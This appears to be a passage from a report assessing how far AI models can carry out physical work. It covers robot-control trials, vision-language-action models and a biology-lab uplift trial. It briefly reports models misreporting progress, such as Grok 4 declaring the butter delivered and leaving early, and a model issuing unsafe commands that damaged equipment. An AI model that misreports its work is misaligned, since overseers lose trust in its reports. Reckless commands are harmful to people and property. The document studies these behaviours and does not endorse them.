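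The researchers also ran a few trials with a real Go2. In one, the robot had to turn round, find a table about 25 feet away marked with a large blue X, and walk up to it. Many models stopped too soon, and some older ones missed the table while reporting that they were getting closer. Grok 4.1 Fast saw the table reflected in a glass door and sent the robot charging at the glass until someone stopped it. In another trial, Opus 4.6 judged that a small bin was safely off to the left, walked the robot into it and dragged it with one of the robot's legs for a couple of metres.

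No model completed a loop of the office corridors by vision alone, even with the researchers' help. The models steered the robot past openings without detecting them, or proceeded as if they had turned into a corridor when they had not. The test was informal and had few runs, but it bears directly on the claim about correcting errors. The camera gave the models feedback on their movements, as sight would for a newcomer to any job, and they misread it.

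### Fetching a beach ball

In August 2025, in a predecessor to the real Go2 trials, eight Anthropic employees with no expertise in robotics spent a day trying to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) was an uplift trial, which compares people who have AI help with similar people who do not. The organisers randomly assigned four employees to a team that could use Claude and four to a team that had only the internet.

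The team with Claude finished seven of the eight tasks and the other team finished six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half the time. Its biggest advantage came in connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors. There are several ways to do this, and some of the advice online is wrong. The team without Claude believed a misleading claim, abandoned the easiest method, and made progress only after the organisers gave it a hint. The team with Claude still made mistakes, such as telling its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds when the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser had to grab the robot.

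Claude could not have done any of this alone at the time. When Anthropic tested this beforehand, Claude Opus 4.1 got stuck on the connection. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes a second phase in which Opus 4.7 worked by itself, except that a researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt, approved the model's commands and let it go on to each new task.

Opus 4.7 took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds, over three trials, to finish the four tasks that both human teams had completed: reading the robot's camera, reading its laser scanner, writing a program to drive it and tracking its position. The team with Claude had needed 181 minutes, and the team without it 361. Opus 4.7 also wrote about a tenth as much code as the team with Claude.

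The ratios are rough because each group had only one team and the tasks took only a day, and experienced roboticists would have been faster than these volunteers. But the change from failing to connect to finishing in ten minutes, in less than a year, is too large to be chance. It shows that a model can use public information to get an unfamiliar commercial machine working, even when some of that information is wrong. It is not evidence about motor skill, because the manufacturer's software controlled the robot's walking.

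Opus 4.7 still failed to bring back the ball. It positioned the robot behind the ball but controlled its pushes poorly. People using the manufacturer's controller had managed to nudge the ball back after some practice, by watching where each push sent it and adjusting the next one. The employees who tried to write a program for this in 2025 had also failed, despite having bodies and long experience of kicking balls. A researcher with more experience of robots later wrote a program that worked. The failure is therefore better evidence that a simple physical skill is hard to put into code than that lacking a body holds a model back.

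### Passing the butter

Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues at Andon Labs, a company that tries out AI models in real jobs, designed *Butter-Bench* (2025) to test a model's judgement, so they made the robot's movement as easy as they could. The robot was a wheeled base with a tray, a camera and a laser scanner, and its own software handled mapping and avoiding obstacles. The model chose from actions such as driving forward, turning, taking a photograph, going to a point on the map and sending a message.

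Five of the tasks were parts of delivering butter in an office, and a sixth was the whole delivery. Six models each tried every task five times. Three people who had not seen the tasks or the layout before used a web page to control the same robot with the same tools. The best model overall, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded in 40 per cent of its runs, while the people succeeded in 95 per cent of theirs.

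| Task | Best result by any model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Find the packages by the exit | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which package holds butter | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the recipient has taken the butter | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a route in short stages | 60% | 100% |
| Complete the whole delivery | 40% | 100% |

The samples are small, and the 60 per cent result for route planning overstates the models' ability. Sharrock and colleagues watched the runs and attributed that result, from Claude Opus 4.1, to luck. Models kept choosing points in a straight line towards the kitchen, through the walls, until repeated failures happened to move the robot round a corner.

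Some of the other failures have little to do with a lack of physical experience. Grok 4 announced that it had delivered the butter and drove off to its charger six seconds later, before anyone could have taken the butter. Knowing to wait for a reply doesn't require experience with a body. Other failures look much more like physical inexperience. Opus 4.1 correctly suspected that a paper bag held the butter, but it turned too far while trying to get a better look, turned back too far, lost its bearings and gave up. During testing, one model drove up to a flight of stairs to photograph it as a warning to the staff, misjudged the distance and went over the edge.

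Sharrock and colleagues also tested a version of Gemini that Google had adapted for reasoning about robots. It scored 27 per cent, below the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro, though with only 30 runs each the difference could easily be due to chance. Either way, the extra training brought no obvious gain in this kind of practical sense.

All six models date from 2025. In a later test, Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot*, Andon Labs ran 15 models through simulated versions of the steps a small drone needs to find and follow a person indoors. It compared their results with those of programs its staff had written with the help of coding agents. Claude Fable 5's best runs matched or beat these programs on four of the five steps, but its average results did so on only three. It fell well short at building a three-dimensional model of the office from video. On a real drone, it followed a person more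 closely than the staff's program did, but it could not get from room to room and flew at a wall it had mistaken for a doorway.

### Newer models and outside testers

Because Anthropic was involved in most of these tests, it is useful to look at others. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, tested three models on RoboDojo, a simulated set of 42 tasks for a two-armed robot, and compared them with 40 policies that other teams had trained specifically to control robots. The language model saw three camera views, without depth measurements, and gave a target position for either hand. Ordinary software planned the path.

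GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 22.5 per cent of the trials, compared with 19.3 per cent for the best of the 40 trained policies. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.9 per cent with the same interface. The comparison with the trained policies slightly favours the language models, because only they received written descriptions of the tasks and how they were scored.

Astra's performance varied widely by task. It aligned blocks correctly in half its attempts, a task no trained policy ever completed, and did well on tasks where the difficulty was understanding the instruction. But it never managed to insert tubes into a rack, which the best policy did 59 per cent of the time, and it succeeded in only 4 per cent of trials on tasks that required precision. This is roughly what the claim about motor practice would predict, though Zhang and colleagues caution that poor depth perception or the interface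 could also be responsible.

Another of their experiments bears on the claim about correcting errors. They took eight pick-up tasks that Astra could already do and interfered with what it saw or did throughout each attempt, without telling it how. Astra still succeeded in all eight with the camera images upside down, and in six with left and right mirrored. It succeeded in three when a random error averaging 10 cm displaced every movement, and in four when the coordinates were reversed. In one of those four, Astra noted that it had forward and backward reversed, and changed its later commands. Eight attempts per condition are too few to establish a success rate, but they show that a general model can notice a physical error and recover from it.

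Showing Astra a demonstration did not help. Its success rate fell from 22.9 to 17.9 per cent when it first saw pictures and hand positions from another example of the task, and to 12.9 per cent when it read a description of them. Perhaps it copied positions that did not suit the new arrangement. In *VIA* (2026), by contrast, written lists of example positions raised the success of two coding agents on simulated tasks, in one case from 62 to 76 per cent. (A coding agent is a language model that can write and run programs in a loop.)

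Zhang and colleagues had planned to repeat their test on real arms but stopped because Astra repeatedly issued unsafe commands, some of which damaged the equipment. Nobody was hurt. A simulated arm does no damage when it hits the table, so a success rate from simulation doesn't show whether the model would damage real equipment, which is one of the main things an operator would want to know.

### Letting the model write its own tools

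The best results come from coding agents that write programs and check what happened. *CaP-X* (2026), a test from March, found that programs written by 12 models still did worse than those written by human experts across seven tasks with robot arms. It also compared higher-level and lower-level interfaces, and *Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent* (2026) reports that the higher-level ones helped small models most. *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026) says that the ready-made commands in higher-level interfaces are convenient, but that lower-level control lets a program express more.

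Seven months later, Chu (2026), in *OpenRUA*, gave Claude Opus 5 almost no ready-made commands. The model had a terminal, a few basic tools, documentation, and the software through which most research robots expose their sensors and motors. It succeeded in 99 per cent of attempts on the *CaP-X* test and 87 per cent on LIBERO-PRO, which is related to the kitchen tasks on which Mythos Preview had succeeded 5.5 per cent of the time when choosing each movement itself. The two LIBERO figures are not directly comparable, since the model, the tasks and the interface all differ. In about half of the episodes, Opus 5 wrote its own programs that adjusted the movement using sensor readings. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) adds that the agent usually wrote its own code for measuring distances as well.

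### Second chances

Scores were lower on an especially hard set of tasks, which Wang and colleagues built by taking 456 tasks from their exam and leaving out those they judged easy or that a smaller OpenAI model had already solved. Using only the robot's sensors, and normally with no chance to start again, GPT-6 Astra solved 34 per cent of the set in one attempt per task. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon solved about a quarter, and the other five models solved 10 per cent or less. All of these tests were in simulation.

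Wang and colleagues then added help to find out what Astra had been missing. They compared results on the 391 tasks that a model could also attempt with complete access to the simulator.

| What Astra could use | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| The robot's sensors only | 28% |
| Sensors and the exact state of every object | 45% |
| Sensors and unlimited resets | 53% |
| Sensors, exact state and resets | 68% |
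| Complete access to the simulator | 77% |

Being able to start again helped Astra more than knowing exactly where everything was. Resets included returning to a saved moment, which let Astra repeat a difficult step without redoing everything before it. About two-thirds of the successes with resets came from an attempt that began this way. The effect of resets was strongest at steps that required precision, such as fitting parts together. Of 91 failures at these steps, running the task again fixed 19 per cent, knowing exactly where everything was fixed 21 per cent, and resets fixed 36 per cent.

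This supports the stronger version of the objection, in which the planner can fail only a few times. The best model achieves much of what it can do with a robot by failing, returning to a saved state and trying again, but a real workshop can't be restored to a saved state. An AI could practice in a simulator first, but only for situations that somebody has simulated well.

### How far the interface changes the verdict

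How well a model performs depends partly on what it is given to control. In Anthropic's study, Mythos Preview failed 94 per cent of the time with the arm and 68 per cent of the time with the cursor. The software that passes messages between the model and its tools also makes a difference. Wang and colleagues found that Astra solved 34 per cent of the hard tasks in OpenAI's own Codex and 22 per cent in Anthropic's Claude Code. That gap is wider than the one between Astra and its nearest rival.

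Success also depends on the model. GPT-5.5 had the same interface as Astra on RoboDojo and achieved almost nothing. In *VIA*, where unmodified coding agents worked through a visual interface, success rose from 38 to 73 to 100 per cent across three successively stronger OpenAI models. A good interface seems to multiply a model's ability, so one that barely helps today's model may help the next one a great deal.

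Testing a language model alone will usually understate what it could do in the world, so a test should include the tools the model could realistically get. Berman and colleagues point out that ready-made walking policies are widely available for most commercial four-legged robots, so a model that cannot move a single leg properly may still be able to walk a robot through a building. For a robot arm, the equivalent is a policy trained on recordings of other robots at work.

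## Training on robot recordings and videos of people

Many of the policies that let robot arms follow written instructions are vision-language-action models (VLAs). They learn partly from recordings of robots that people steered by remote control. They are therefore weak evidence about systems trained on text alone, but much better evidence about how much physical experience a policy needs and whether experience from one robot is useful on another.

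### How a VLA learns

Engineers start with a vision-language model, trained on web pages and captioned pictures to answer questions about images. An operator then steers a robot, often by moving a second pair of arms that the robot copies, while a computer records the camera images, joint angles and commands. The operator may repeat a short task hundreds of times.

In training, the model receives a moment from a recording and predicts the commands that came next. The engineers adjust its settings to make this average as large as possible:

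E[log π(a | o, c)]

- o is what the robot sensed just before, mainly camera images and joint angles.
- c is the context, usually a written instruction such as "fold the towel".
- a is the short run of commands that the operator actually sent next.
- π(a | o, c) is the probability that the policy gave to those commands, and E means the average over all the recordings.

This formula measures only how closely the policy imitates the operator, whereas the reward in simulation measured results, such as how far the block had turned. A policy can therefore score well without finishing the task. Failures often start when a small error moves the robot into a position that no operator reached, because the recordings contain no example of recovering from it.

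*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent VLA from the American company Physical Intelligence. It combines a version of Google's Gemma 3 that has four billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, with a smaller network of 860 million parameters that produces the movements. The smaller network outputs 50 commands at a time, which is one second of movement on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25, then switches to a new prediction based on newer camera images. Control is therefore open-loop for a fraction of a second at a time and closed-loop over longer periods. Each prediction takes between 38 and 127 milliseconds, whereas the general-purpose models in Anthropic's robot study needed seconds.

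The movement network starts with random numbers and refines them in five steps into a smooth motion. This lets it produce one of several good movements rather than their average. If half the operators steered the arm around a cup on the left and half on the right, a network that predicted the average would drive the arm into the cup.

### What the web training adds

Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, was an early test of how much web data helps a robot act. Its developers wrote robot movements as strings of numbers so that a vision-language model could produce them the way it produces words. They trained the model on web data and recordings of robots in office kitchens, then tested it with objects, backgrounds and rooms that were not in the recordings. It succeeded in 62 per cent of trials. RT-1, an earlier model trained on the robot recordings without the web data, succeeded in 32 per cent.

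RT-2 was also a far bigger network than RT-1, so web data can't account for all of its improvement. A control experiment gives stronger evidence that web data helped. The developers trained a smaller version of RT-2 from scratch on robot recordings alone, and it did very badly.

The web data helped RT-2 recognise things. For example, it could move a drinks can to a photograph of a celebrity who appeared in none of the robot recordings. But its developers reported that it learned no new movements from the web data, and could only use those in the robot data for new purposes.

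π0.7 uses web training in a further way. A separate model, which had learned to edit images from web data, generates a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later, and the policy moves towards it. Ai and colleagues found that these pictures helped with unusual requests such as "pick up the fruit on the largest plate". The pictures were essential when they asked the robot to take food out of a microwave and put it in a fridge. The company had recorded this journey only in the other direction, and policies trained on such one-sided data tend to ignore the instruction and repeat the habit.

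### Learning from bad examples

Developers usually select their best recordings for training. Ai and colleagues also included clumsy demonstrations, failures and thousands of attempts by earlier models, along with first-person videos of people, public robot datasets and web data. They labelled the robot recordings with the time taken, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When the robot is working, its instructions specify quality 5 and no mistakes.

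They tested the labels using laundry tasks, training one model with labels and one without on each of four sets of recordings: the best 30 per cent, the best 50, the best 80 and all of them. Adding worse recordings could make the model worse if they were unlabelled, but the model kept improving when they were labelled. Poor attempts are useful for learning to correct errors because they show the robot in awkward positions that a smooth demonstration never reaches. Removing the most varied fifth of the robot data also hurt performance on unfamiliar tasks much more than removing a random fifth.

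Ai and colleagues report success rates often above 90 per cent on tasks in the training data, and 60 to 80 per cent on new tasks or on familiar tasks with a new robot. The new tasks included pressing the plunger of a cafetière and wiping a pair of headphones. These rates are high by the standards of robotics, but a robot that had to complete ten steps in a row, with an 80 per cent chance of success at each and no retries, would finish about 11 per cent of the time.

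### Folding a shirt with unfamiliar arms

Physical Intelligence had recorded people using small, light robot arms to fold laundry, but had never recorded the task on a pair of UR5e arms, which are much larger and heavier industrial machines. With the generated pictures to guide it, π0.7 folded a T-shirt on the UR5e in 80 per cent of attempts. Operators of the small robot tilt the gripper to pin the cloth against the table, but on the UR5e the model gripped the cloth from straight above, which suits the longer arms.

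For comparison, ten of the company's most experienced operators tried the same task by remote control, three times each, without practice. They had spent an average of 375 hours steering robots but had never folded a shirt with these arms. They succeeded about 81 per cent of the time. On a score that gave credit for partial progress, they got 91 per cent, slightly more than the model's 86.

The comparison is fair, but it shows only so much. The operators were on their first attempts with an awkward machine, and any of them could have folded the shirt by hand in seconds. The model had also learned from the UR5e doing other jobs, such as putting a pouch in a backpack, so only using it for laundry was new. The scoring was also lenient, counting each fold as complete if its edge was within five inches of the right place, although full marks also required a neat final shape.

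Even so, nobody had to teach the UR5e to fold, which counts against the view that each robot body must learn each skill for itself. Earlier, the performance of a policy trained in simulation on one robot hand had collapsed when OpenAI rebuilt the equipment. π0.7 worked despite a much larger change, most likely because it was trained on many kinds of robot.

### The sweet potato

Physical Intelligence's announcement *π0.7* (2026) describes a robot's attempts to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer. Given just the overall instruction, the robot made a few false starts and completed only part of the job. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps with commands such as "open the air fryer". Ai and colleagues then used the coaching sessions to train a second model to issue the next command based on the camera view. With this model giving the commands, the robot performed about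 as well as it had with a live coach.

After a long search for where the model had learned about air fryers, Physical Intelligence found two recordings of its own robot with one in somebody's home, including one in which the robot pushed the basket shut. It also found a clip in DROID, a public collection of recordings of a different robot arm. The company describes all of these as quite different from the new task. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* disagrees, because the arm in the DROID clip opens an air-fryer drawer and puts a bottle inside, which is a small step from doing the same with a sweet potato.

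Ai and colleagues accept that nobody can say for certain which tasks are new to a model trained on so much data. They argue that this makes little practical difference, since a user only cares whether the robot does as it is told. That is reasonable for kitchen tasks, but less reassuring for tasks that don't closely resemble any in the recordings. The robot still needed coaching to use the air fryer, even though the recordings included a similar task.

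The person coaching the robot knew how air fryers work and could see what it was doing. But the coaching consisted entirely of words, so a language model might be able to provide it. The language models that supervised MolmoAct had mixed results, though.

### Watching people

Recording robots is slow, but people do useful things with their hands all day. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) asked whether a robot could learn from videos of people. Most of the work took place at Physical Intelligence.

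People wore a camera on the head, and in most tests one on each wrist, while they repeated four household tasks for a total of 14 hours. Software reconstructed the position of each hand, and Kareer and colleagues trained an earlier VLA, π0.5, on these movements as if the person were another kind of robot. They mixed in an equal amount of robot data from the most similar task available. The robot was then tested on something that only the videos had shown.

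| Task | Score without the videos | Score with the videos |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy a spice rack in an unfamiliar home | 32% | 71% |
| Tidy a dresser in an unfamiliar home | 25% | 50% |
| Clear a table of unfamiliar objects | 53% | 63% |
| Sort eggs into two cartons by colour | 57% | 78% |

Without the videos, the robot put eggs in either carton more or less at random. It could already pick up an egg, and it learned from the videos where each one should go. It learned when to close its gripper from robot recordings alone, because the software could not reliably measure how far a person's hand was open around an object.

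Kareer and colleagues also varied the robot training that models received before the videos of people. The videos did not help a model trained on none of the company's general robot data, or on only a quarter of its variety. They clearly helped models trained on at least three-quarters of the variety, and helped most when the data included other types of robot. In the well-trained models, human and robot recordings of similar actions produced similar patterns of activity, while in the model without this earlier training the patterns were entirely separate.

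This supports the sceptics on one point, since training on the videos helped only models that already had plenty of physical experience. But a model with little robot training may have moved too badly to show what it had learned from the videos, so video alone can probably teach more than the experiment showed. Unlike random clips from the internet, the videos were staged for the purpose by people who kept their hands in view and described every step in writing.

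### Tests that the makers did not run

Physical Intelligence ran all these trials with its own robots and scoring. Outsiders have had less impressive results, mostly with older models. In 2025, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tested π0, the first model in the series, in more than 300 trials in their own laboratory. Without extra training, it succeeded at simple tasks roughly 20 to 50 per cent of the time, and it sometimes froze partway through.

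LIBERO-PRO, the simulated test on which Claude Opus 5 later did well, was designed in 2025 to find out whether vision-language-action models had memorised the original LIBERO tasks. Leading models that scored over 90 per cent on the original dropped to zero under some of the changed conditions. Some kept grasping in the same way after the target was replaced with an irrelevant object or the instruction was turned into nonsense, so they were replaying a movement rather than responding to the camera images or the instruction. On RoboDojo in 2026, none of the specially trained policies matched GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model.

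In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a list of household events for humanoid robots, from opening a door with a round knob to buttoning and hanging up a dress shirt. He thought home robots were 15 years away. According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, robots beat the challenge within months. Holson's list is a good check on predictions that a task is out of reach, but completing an event once doesn't show how often a robot would succeed in an unfamiliar house. Teams can also train for events they know about in advance, which is the problem that LIBERO-PRO exposed.

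### A hundred thousand years of reading

If VLAs fail on unfamiliar tasks because they were trained on too little data, more recordings should help. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025), Ken Goldberg, a Berkeley roboticist and co-founder of the parcel-sorting robotics company Ambi Robotics, describes the size of the shortage. He estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to get through the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest set of recordings of remote-controlled robots he knew of contained about one year of data.

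Ordinary assumptions give a similar figure for text alone. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, without sleep, the calculation is:

15 trillion × 0.75 ÷ 250 = 45 billion minutes, or about 86,000 years

Goldberg concludes that at the current rate, it would take 100,000 years to produce a robot with as much training data as ChatGPT. He means this as a provocation, since he expects general-purpose robots eventually. The rate has already changed, and by November 2025 the company Generalist AI said it had 270,000 hours (about 31 years) of recordings of physical handling work and was adding 10,000 hours a week. At that speed, collecting the rest would take about 1,700 years. A fleet of 20,000 robots, each recording 12 hours of work a day, could collect it in about ten years.

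The comparison also depends on robots needing as many hours of data as language models do, which nobody has shown. An hour of robot recording contains far more data than the text a person reads in an hour, though most of it repeats what the camera recorded a moment earlier. A VLA also starts from a model already trained on text. Goldberg's figure is a reasonable measure of how little robot data exists, but it doesn't reliably predict when robots will have enough.

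He sees problems with using online video and simulation as shortcuts. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but software can't yet recover exact finger movements from two-dimensional images, and simulators are still unreliable for tasks where a robot handles objects. *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026), a later interview, discusses the same shortage, which Goldberg considers worst for skilled handling.

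### What a camera leaves out

Rodney Brooks criticises companies such as Tesla and Figure for trying to teach robots to use their hands by showing them videos of people. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, an essay from September 2025, he argues that these videos are the wrong kind of data because they don't record what the hands feel.

Brooks's best evidence comes from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. A woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, she fumbles, drops a match, fails to pick it up from the table, and takes about four times as long. She can still see everything, and she has a lifetime of practice. According to Brooks, a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors that respond to light pressure, including around a thousand in each fingertip.

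Brooks also argues from history. Machine learning succeeded with speech and pictures after engineers had spent decades working out how to record, compress and transmit both so that people elsewhere could understand them. That work taught engineers which parts of the signal matter, and nobody has done the same for touch. He expects the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. He has a stake in the question, which he discloses, because his company sells wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid firms for investors.

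The numbed woman did eventually light the match. Touch had made her faster and more reliable, but a plan that allows for slow work may not need it. π0.7 folds shirts, peels vegetables and makes espresso using cameras and joint positions. Joint positions carry some information about force, because an arm that stops short of where the controller sent it has usually met resistance. In a passage that Brooks quotes, Holson explains that folding suits such robots because it takes little force, a pinching grip is enough, and an error of one to three centimetres does no harm. Starting a bolt in its thread allows much less error, as do most assembly and repair tasks.

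Brooks is probably right about fine work when a robot learns from video alone. His argument is weaker against learning from recordings in general, because engineers can add the signals that video lacks. He describes a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that attaches a robot hand to a person's glove. The person works with the robot hand and feels some of the force on its joints, while the system records data from its touch sensors. Few such recordings exist yet.

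### One robot's practice, every robot's skill

Ai and colleagues have already shown that one model can learn skills that other models gained through practice. The company had earlier trained separate specialist models for laundry, espresso and box building, partly by letting each practise on real robots and learn from its successes and failures. π0.7, a single model, trained on recordings of the specialists at work. It matched their success rates, and folded the hardest laundry and built boxes faster than they did. When Ai and colleagues left out the recordings produced by earlier models, π0.7 did worse at these tasks, especially in speed.

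Goldberg recommends that companies collect robot data through commercial work. They start with robots that do one useful job, use recordings of that work to improve every machine in the fleet, and then move on to a related job. Ambi's sorting machines handled more than 100 million parcels in four years and collected 22 years' worth of data, which the company has used to teach other machines to stack. Staff still step in a few times an hour when a machine drops something. Ambi and the driverless-taxi firm Waymo, Goldberg's two examples, also rely on conventional engineering to make their robots dependable enough to start work.

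A vision-language-action model (VLA) is not a brain in a vat, because it has learned from real arms moving real objects. But any AI with a copy of the model can use what it learned. Contrary to the objection, then, an agent does not need to gain the experience itself if it controls a machine of similar build.

Here the objection is reduced to how much experience a task requires and who will supply it. Physical Intelligence has released π0 and π0.5 for anyone to download, and in 2025 it estimated that between 1 and 20 hours of recordings were enough to adapt π0 to a range of new tasks. People have already supplied most of the experience an AI would need to get laundry folded. If few people do a job, or those who do it keep it secret, the AI would need a suitable robot, someone to steer it and probably extra parts to replace those broken during practice.

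## Measuring how well written advice guides human hands

An AI without a robot may still get physical work done if people can follow its instructions. Their success depends on how much of the job can be conveyed in words and pictures, so measuring it tests the claim about unwritten knowledge. Researchers have done this most carefully in biology laboratories, because AI companies and governments worry that a chatbot could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus.

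### How an uplift trial works

Learning laboratory skills takes much longer than the day Anthropic's two small teams spent on the robot and the beach ball. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial so far. Active Site, a non-profit organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial for eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

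The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects, so they often knew some of the theory.

An independent statistician used a computer program to assign participants at random to two groups. One group of 77 could use the web and any language model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous biology questions switched off. The other 76 had only the web. If participants had chosen whether to use AI, the keener ones might have picked it, and the effect of their enthusiasm would have looked like an effect of the AI. Random assignment prevents systematic differences in talent and enthusiasm between the groups, though they can still differ by chance.

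The comparison group needs web access because a beginner can learn a lot from YouTube, and comparing AI with no help at all would overstate what the AI adds. Active Site blocked chatbots and AI-written search summaries for this group. It also blocked email and messaging for everyone, so nobody could ask an expert.

A trial also needs an endpoint, the result that will count as success, which researchers fix in advance so that they can't pick the most flattering result afterwards. In this trial, the endpoint was completing three tasks: keeping human cells alive and growing, assembling pieces of DNA, and using cells to produce a harmless virus of a kind common in gene therapy. The tasks resemble the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how, and participants chose their own materials from a list that included useless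 ones. They could try each task as often as they liked during 39 four-hour sessions. The staff who measured the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The last decision is how many people to recruit. When Hong and colleagues planned the trial, they assumed that 19 per cent of the comparison group and 40 per cent of the AI group would succeed. With about 75 people in each group, they would have a 90 per cent chance of detecting that difference.

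### What the 153 beginners achieved

Very few people in either group completed the three tasks. Four of the 77 with AI succeeded, and five of the 76 without it.

| Completing all three tasks | With AI | Web only |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed in planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Observed | 5.2% | 6.6% |

(Superforecasters are people with unusually good records in forecasting contests.)

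A difference of one person is weak evidence about whether AI helped. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95 per cent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), a result compatible with AI making success much rarer or more than twice as common. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that, with so few successes, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds.

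The low success rate in the AI group is more informative than the comparison. Only four of the 77 beginners with access to the models completed the work in eight weeks. That result is compatible with a true success rate of roughly 1 to 13 per cent, well below the 27 per cent in the forecasts.

AI seemed to help with single tasks. In the AI group, 69 per cent kept their cells growing to the required standard, compared with 55 per cent of the others, and they reached it about six days sooner. If AI made no difference, a gap in success rates at least that large in AI's favour would occur by chance about 6 per cent of the time, just above the usual 5 per cent cutoff for statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was 80 to 62.5 per cent, which is statistically significant. That comparison is less trustworthy because it excludes people who dropped out or missed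 too many sessions, and AI may have affected who stayed.

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in the trial, including two simpler measurement exercises, and estimated that AI makes a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so it includes no effect, although the probability that AI helps is 86 per cent under their model. They chose this analysis after seeing how few successes there were in the trial, which is a reason to treat the estimate as a good guess. The AI group also got further before failing, with a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked.

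Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. One would expect this preference for video if part of the skill is easier to show than to describe. The AI users found the models less helpful in the eighth week than in the second, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

The trial left out several difficulties that someone working alone would face. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified the DNA task and didn't require participants to use the product of one task in the next. On the other hand, four new leading models came out during the trial, and participants got access to some of them only in the last weeks, according to an account by someone who helped run it, published by METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more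 than a year, which helps explain why there are so few similar trials. No comparable trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared by early November 2026.

METR's account describes several people revising their estimates of the risk somewhat downwards in response to the result. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters also considered what they would conclude if a later trial found that AI made beginners five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling of the chance of an outbreak caused by people, a smaller effect than the one in the lab.

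### Bad advice or unskilled hands

Beginners can fail because they lack manual skill or because the written advice is wrong, and skill would not fix wrong advice. The trial therefore does not necessarily confirm that tacit knowledge protects against misuse, although some commentators took it that way.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined this possibility using participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They work with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, and the RAND Corporation, a research institute. They focused on the DNA task, which started with a puzzle that needed no laboratory work. Participants had to choose the right pieces from a set of 17 and a suitable method for joining them.

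The original analysis may have understated how often people succeeded at the manual work. It counted 56 people in the AI group who had asked for the right pieces, of whom 12 (21 per cent) made the right DNA. But many of the other 44 had also ordered wrong pieces and used those. According to the notebooks, only 33 people used the right pieces in their last attempt, and only 29 of those also used a method that could have worked. The success rate for the manual part could therefore be as high as 12 in 29, or 41 per cent.

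The higher figure probably overstates the beginners' manual skill a little, since people who solved the puzzle may also have been more careful at the bench. Still, 31 of the 60 people who ordered materials had gone wrong before their manual skill could matter. Incorrect advice from the models often contributed. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* quotes Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, as saying that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

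Having a body would not have helped a model with this puzzle, because the answer was in the DNA sequences. The models reasoned badly about text, and newer models have been getting better at that. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, and they expect a new trial to find a larger benefit. That seems likely for the DNA task, but better advice about which pieces to use would not help the 17 people who chose correctly and still failed.

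### Models that outscore virologists

The trial's result surprised people partly because language models were already beating specialists on written tests of laboratory troubleshooting. SecureBio published the best known of these, the Virology Capabilities Test, in 2025. It has 322 questions, many with images, about practical problems in virology. Three dozen experts answered questions chosen to suit their own fields and averaged 22 per cent. OpenAI's o3, one of the models available in the trial, outscored 94 per cent of the experts.

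By May 2026, the latest models were scoring between 55 and 61 per cent, according to the Hindustan Times. In a study by Scale AI's research division, beginners who took the test with a language model's help scored 28 per cent, better than the experts but much worse than the latest models alone. The beginners had older models, which accounts for some of the gap. The rest suggests that people lose some of a model's accuracy when they choose what to ask and which answers to believe.

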